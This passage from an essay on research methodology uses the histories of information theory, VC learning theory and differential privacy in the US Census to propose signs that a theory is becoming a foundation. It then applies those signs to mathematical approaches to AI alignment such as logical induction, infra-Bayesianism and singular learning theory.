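How quickly engineers used the theory depends on what counts as use. Kline (2004), in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?*, writes that communications engineers were sceptical and did not apply it successfully until the late 1960s, in space and computer communications. That is fair for error-correcting codes, which took decades to come near capacity, but other uses came much sooner. In 1952 David Huffman, a student in Robert Fano's class at MIT, found a procedure that always gives the shortest code of the kind in Shannon's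 four-letter example. That year Ernest Kretzmer of Bell Laboratories also measured the statistics of television pictures to estimate how much channel capacity a better code could save. A few years later, he and two colleagues designed a simple code that sent drawings by fax at about 12% of the usual rate. Nelson Blachman calculated the capacity of existing radio systems and found that varying only the strength of a signal, or only its phase, wasted some of what the channel could carry.

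Some attempts failed. Two engineers who studied how to send ten-digit messages over telephone lines concluded that the choice of code hardly mattered for messages that short. Pierce recalled that engineers also tried to squeeze signals into narrower channels, which was the wrong direction. Still, he thought the theory had separated the possible from the impossible, and that clever people had stopped inventing schemes equivalent to perpetual motion.

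Popularity was a much worse guide to which theories were foundations. Pierce judges that most papers on information theory published up to 1950 had nothing to do with Shannon's work. One researcher estimated that the ear takes in 50,000 bits per second and the eye 4.3 million, rates Pierce thought unreasonably high. Shannon's theorems concern codes that an engineer is free to choose, but the body's code is already given, and nobody knew the details of the source or the destination.

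By 1956 people were applying information theory to biology, psychology, linguistics and economics. In *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) warned that it had perhaps grown "to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but only after slow work on hypotheses and experiments. He pointed out that experiments, not theorems, must establish whether a person sometimes acts like an ideal decoder. Librarians who wanted a scientific basis for their field ran into the difficulty he had in mind, because they needed to help readers find meaningful documents and Shannon's measure of information ignores meaning.

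In those years, the useful evidence about whether information theory would become a foundation came from engineers, who had something to lose if it was wrong. They used it to measure their own equipment, solved problems defined precisely in its terms, and gave up on schemes that it ruled out. Mathematicians' doubts and other fields' enthusiasm were poor predictors of whether it would become one.

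### VC theory and the bounds that stopped mattering

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began developing VC theory in the late 1960s to explain when a system that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. Its central quantity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can divide the corners of a triangle into two labeled groups in all eight possible ways, but no set of four points can be divided in all sixteen.

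Suppose a class has VC dimension d and the learner sees m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

|error on new examples − error on training examples| ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where C is a fixed constant. With C = 1, d = 10, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 0.038. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, explain that, apart from the constant, this is the best possible bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples. When some classifier in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed has matching upper and lower bounds too. Researchers had known these to within a logarithmic factor since 1989, and Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the factor.

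VC theory had a precise quantity and both halves of a limit theorem. It also had engineering consequences, since Vapnik and his colleagues drew on it to develop support vector machines, which were among the most popular classifiers of the 1990s and 2000s.

The bound is useless for large neural networks, whose VC dimension is usually at least their number of parameters. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, the formula allows a gap of about 4, although no error rate can exceed 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that only 72 neurons in the first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous for a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so those neurons have 56,448 incoming weights, nearly one for every training image.

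A better constant could not have made the VC bound useful for these networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that standard image networks could fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. With ten possible labels, a network that has memorised random ones gets 90% of new images wrong, so the gap between its error on new images and its training error is 0.9. A bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples must cover that case, so it cannot guarantee a gap below 0.9 for the same network trained on correct labels. The VC bound also gets worse as networks grow, whereas their actual errors tend to fall or stay level, so someone who used the bound to guide design would have kept networks small.

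The theorem was correct, but it was about the worst possible data. Shannon's capacity is useful because an engineer can measure the noise on a particular line. A limit that had to hold for every possible kind of noise would be zero. Infra-Bayesian regret bounds carry some of the same risk, since they cover the worst environment that a hypothesis allows. They avoid it only if people can write down hypotheses that exclude enough environments.

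Later bounds do better by taking the trained network into account. Dziugaite and Roy measured complexity by the KL divergence between a distribution over weights fixed before training and one chosen afterwards, and guaranteed error rates of at most 16–22% on a two-class version of the digits. Testing the same networks on images kept out of training guaranteed an error rate of at most about 3%. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) used compression to get non-vacuous bounds for a language model with 70 billion parameters. But a non-vacuous bound can still be weak. The best bound for the small language model GPT-2 in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing at random.

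Mathematicians are still refining classical learning theory, as the history in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) shows. A field can keep producing good theorems long after they stop applying to the systems people care about. The test for a precise quantity is therefore whether it answers a practical question about systems people are building now.

### Differential privacy, from definition to census

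Differential privacy began in 2006 as a definition by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomised method M for publishing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S).

If someone thinks a neighbour's record is equally likely to have either of two values, statistics published with an ε of 0.5 can raise their confidence in one of them to at most 62%, whatever else they know and whatever calculation they do. The simplest method adds random noise to each count, with an average size of 1/ε, or 2 people in this case. An error of that size makes no difference to the total for a city but can matter a great deal for a city block. Privacy losses also add up, so two tables with an ε of 0.5 each use up a privacy budget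 of 1.

The definition of differential privacy followed a theorem about how much error privacy requires. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that if an agency answers enough questions about n people with errors much smaller than √n, someone can reconstruct nearly the whole database from the answers. Adding noise of roughly √n to about n such answers is enough to satisfy a slightly weaker form of differential privacy. For questions of this kind, the achievability result therefore nearly matches the converse.

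This mattered to the US Census Bureau, which published about 150 billion statistics for 2010, many of them for blocks with an average of 29 residents. The Bureau protected people mainly by swapping some households' records with those of similar households nearby, and it assumed that tables were much safer to publish than individual records. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) calls this assumption provably false, citing Dinur and Nissim.

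The Bureau confirmed it by attacking its own tables. Its staff reconstructed individual records from a small portion of the 2010 tables, and 91.8% of these records matched the confidential data on block, sex, approximate age, race and ethnicity. Even in the smallest blocks, which swapping was mainly meant to protect, 74% matched. For 2020, the Bureau replaced swapping as its main protection with a system based on differential privacy.

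*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the new system adds noise to selected counts and reconciles them with a few totals that the Bureau had decided to publish exactly. The system then creates an artificial record for every person and housing unit, and the Bureau makes its tables from these records. The deployed system was messier than the definition, since the exact totals fall outside the privacy accounting. *Census TopDown* (2022) calls the system's overall guarantees "poorly understood".

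A working attack can persuade people faster than a theorem. In 2008 researchers showed that published genetic averages could reveal whether a particular person had taken part in a medical study. The US National Institutes of Health restricted access to such data within weeks, before anyone had worked out the full mathematics. The Census Bureau first presented its attack in 2018, fifteen years after Dinur and Nissim's theorem, although the computing power and software it needed had become available only during those years.

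The deployment may not last. MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned the Bureau from adding noise to its statistics. The Bureau may now publish only less detailed statistics, or none. John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, expects the detail to fall drastically. In August, officials conceded that the ban would prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

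The ban is not evidence against the theory, because nobody found a mistake in it. If anything, the outcome is what one would expect from the theorem, since an agency that stops adding noise must give up either detail or privacy, whether or not its managers believe in differential privacy.

Differential privacy passes all three tests, but designers choose its quantity, ε, whereas engineers measure the capacity of a channel. Alignment researchers could likewise succeed with a standard that developers build to, even if they never find a quantity they can measure in existing networks.

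### Four signs worth looking for

These cases suggest four indicators that a theory is becoming a foundation. Each has a weakness that the same cases help to expose.

**A foundation is used by people who do not share its creators' aims.** A telephone engineer in 1952 had no stake in Shannon's reputation, and census officials had a legal duty to protect confidentiality. People like this drop a theory that does not help them. But the psychologists and librarians of the 1950s were outsiders too, so the user must also have something to lose if the theory is wrong. Citing a theorem to justify a decision already made does not count. An outsider who tests a theory and reports unfavorable results provides better evidence than a friendly citation. A group at UCLA did this when it measured relatives of the learning coefficient in a billion-parameter model.

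**One sign of a foundation is a correct prediction about a trained system, made in advance, that rival methods miss.** A single test on trained systems can reveal a lot. Theorists had known since the 1990s that the VC dimension could be a poor guide to large networks, but the random-label experiment showed that a whole family of bounds had the same problem. The prediction should come in advance because researchers can usually find some quantity that rises or falls with whatever they have already observed. Rival methods should miss it because a correct prediction is weak evidence for a theory if everyone expected it. In AI the strongest rivals are often easy to compute, such as accuracy on held-out data, the curvature of the loss, or a simple classifier trained on a network's activity. A young theory can meet this indicator sooner than the others, since it takes only one good experiment and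 nobody has to adopt the theory first.

One sign of a foundation is a converse that leads engineers to abandon a line of work. Such a decision is harder to explain away than a successful method, which people can always say trial and error would have found anyway. Inventors gave up on codes that would beat capacity, and the Census Bureau gave up on swapping. But a converse with the wrong assumptions can end work that should continue, as the VC bound would have done for large networks had engineers heeded it. Before stopping, engineers need to check that the theorem's worst case resembles the cases they face.

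**One sign of a foundation is that others report its number by default.** Engineers quote a code's distance from the Shannon limit, and readers of a paper on private data release expect to see ε. Once readers expect a number, researchers have to explain leaving it out. This sign appears late, and people can also report a bad measure out of habit, so it is the strongest evidence when people use the number to make decisions.

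For AI systems, such a number would most naturally appear in system cards, which describe a model and its developer's tests of it, or in the risk reports that some laboratories publish. A local learning coefficient, a mediation error or an extracted transition probability in one of these documents would be strong evidence that the theory behind it is a foundation if the laboratory had used the number to decide whether to release a model, and weak evidence if it appeared only as background research.

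### Elegance, theorem counts and likeness to Shannon

Outsiders can't tell much from a theory's elegance. VC theory is elegant, whereas Shannon's article struck the mathematician Joseph Doob as barely mathematical. Elegance may help researchers decide what to work on, but it can't replace a result about real systems.

Resemblance to information theory is even easier to overrate, because anyone can deliberately imitate it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, Qian (2026) sets out to do for value what Shannon did for information. Qian defines value without reference to morality, price or psychology, as the rate at which an agent turns a resource into progress towards its goal. Qian then derives a logarithmic formula from axioms, as Shannon derived entropy, and gives a "coding theorem" under which observing a signal Y about the world X can raise an agent's growth rate by at most I(X;Y).

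The theorem gives a growth rate that an agent can achieve and proves that no strategy can beat it. For example, suppose an agent bets repeatedly at even odds on a fair coin, after seeing a signal that is right 89% of the time. The mutual information between the signal and the coin is 0.5 bits. The best strategy is to bet 89% of its money on the side the signal indicates and 11% on the other. Over many rounds, this multiplies the money by about 1.41, or 2^0.5, per round, and no other strategy grows it faster.

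But John Kelly published the core of this result in 1956, and Qian acknowledges that none of the mechanisms is individually new. Qian also tested the theory on language models and found that growth closely tracked mutual information. Qian registered the predictions in advance, which is good practice, but Kelly's theory already predicts this result, so the test does not favour the new theory over Kelly's. In another experiment, Qian used prices to divide work among several models. This did no better than an engineer who took costs into account, and Qian describes its contribution as "principled measurement, not outperformance".

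An error in earlier versions also shows how an analogy can mislead. Qian had claimed, by analogy with transmitters sharing a channel, that the total growth of several agents could not exceed what they jointly knew. Outside reviewers found a counterexample: two agents who both see the world perfectly and each bet their own money can both grow at the maximum rate, so their total is twice the supposed limit. The analogy fails because these agents don't interfere with each other as transmitters on a shared channel do. Qian corrected the claim in the fifth version.

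### What theorems are worth when proofs are cheap

A long list of theorems used to be some evidence that many skilled people thought a theory worth their time, because each proof took them weeks or years. It is weaker evidence now that AI can do much of the work. For example, language models helped prove the conjecture about natural latents, then helped tighten and extend the result.

A long list of theorems about natural latents or infradistributions might now show only that someone asked an AI for them. Correctness is less of a worry than before, because a computer can check the proofs. But this confirms only that the theorems follow from the definitions, not that a definition of "agent" or "concept" fits the agents and concepts people are worried about.

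Choosing the definition may therefore remain the harder part. Language models helped with the conjecture about natural latents only after people had stated it exactly. Before 1948, Pierce writes, communication engineers had not managed to formulate their problem and had no measure of what they were dealing with. Nobody could have asked a machine to prove the capacity theorem before someone had thought of capacity. Privacy researchers were in a similar position in 2003, when they could prove that detailed statistics leak private information but had no agreed definition of a safe method.

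AI may also get better at proposing definitions, and bad ones are already easier to discard because proofs take less work. Researchers can work out what a proposed definition implies, look for counterexamples, and drop it within days if it fails. Missing results also become stronger evidence against a theory. If capable systems repeatedly try and fail to find a useful convergence rate for logical induction, that failure will count against the theory more than the same gap did in 2016, when only a handful of people had looked.

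### What would raise or lower each candidate's standing

The case for **logical induction** would be strongest if researchers proved a learning rate for some useful family of statements, such as the outputs of long computations, and then found that a language model's probabilities improve at about that rate as it reasons for longer. The theory would then describe something in a real system that ordinary calibration tests do not measure. The case would weaken if simple trading programs could exploit the models that reason best about mathematics as easily as those that reason worst, because resistance to traders would then have little to do with good reasoning in practice.

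**Infra-Bayesianism** would gain most from an agent that learns a many-step task while other people or programs respond to it, and keeps its losses within a useful bound calculated beforehand. Standard robust methods should fail on this task because nobody can supply an accurate simulator. A proof that efficient algorithms can achieve such bounds only on problems that existing methods already handle would weaken the theory's case as a foundation, because designers could not use its regret theorems even though they would still be true.

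The case for **singular learning theory** would be much stronger if its measurements predicted, better than curvature alone, which of several equally safe models would lose their safety training soonest. The case would be weaker if other groups repeated the UCLA measurements in several large models and found each time that curvature accounts for nearly everything. Sampling methods could still be useful then, but not because of algebraic geometry.

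The theory of **natural abstractions** would look more like a foundation if mediation and redundancy errors measured in one language model were better than ordinary similarity scores at predicting which concepts a separately trained model shares. Its case would weaken if everyday concepts such as "tree" translated easily between models despite having large errors for every sensible choice of observables, because some other property would then explain why minds can understand each other.

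The best evidence for **selection theorems** would come from auditing an agent that nobody had built around an explicit world model. The auditor would question the agent, find a false belief about the effects of some action, and predict a failure that ordinary testing had missed. It would be discouraging to find an agent that handles a wide range of real tasks well but whose choices imply very different probabilities for the same event from one question to the next. The theorems would still be correct, since such an agent would not meet their premises, but like the VC bound they would describe systems other than the ones people build.
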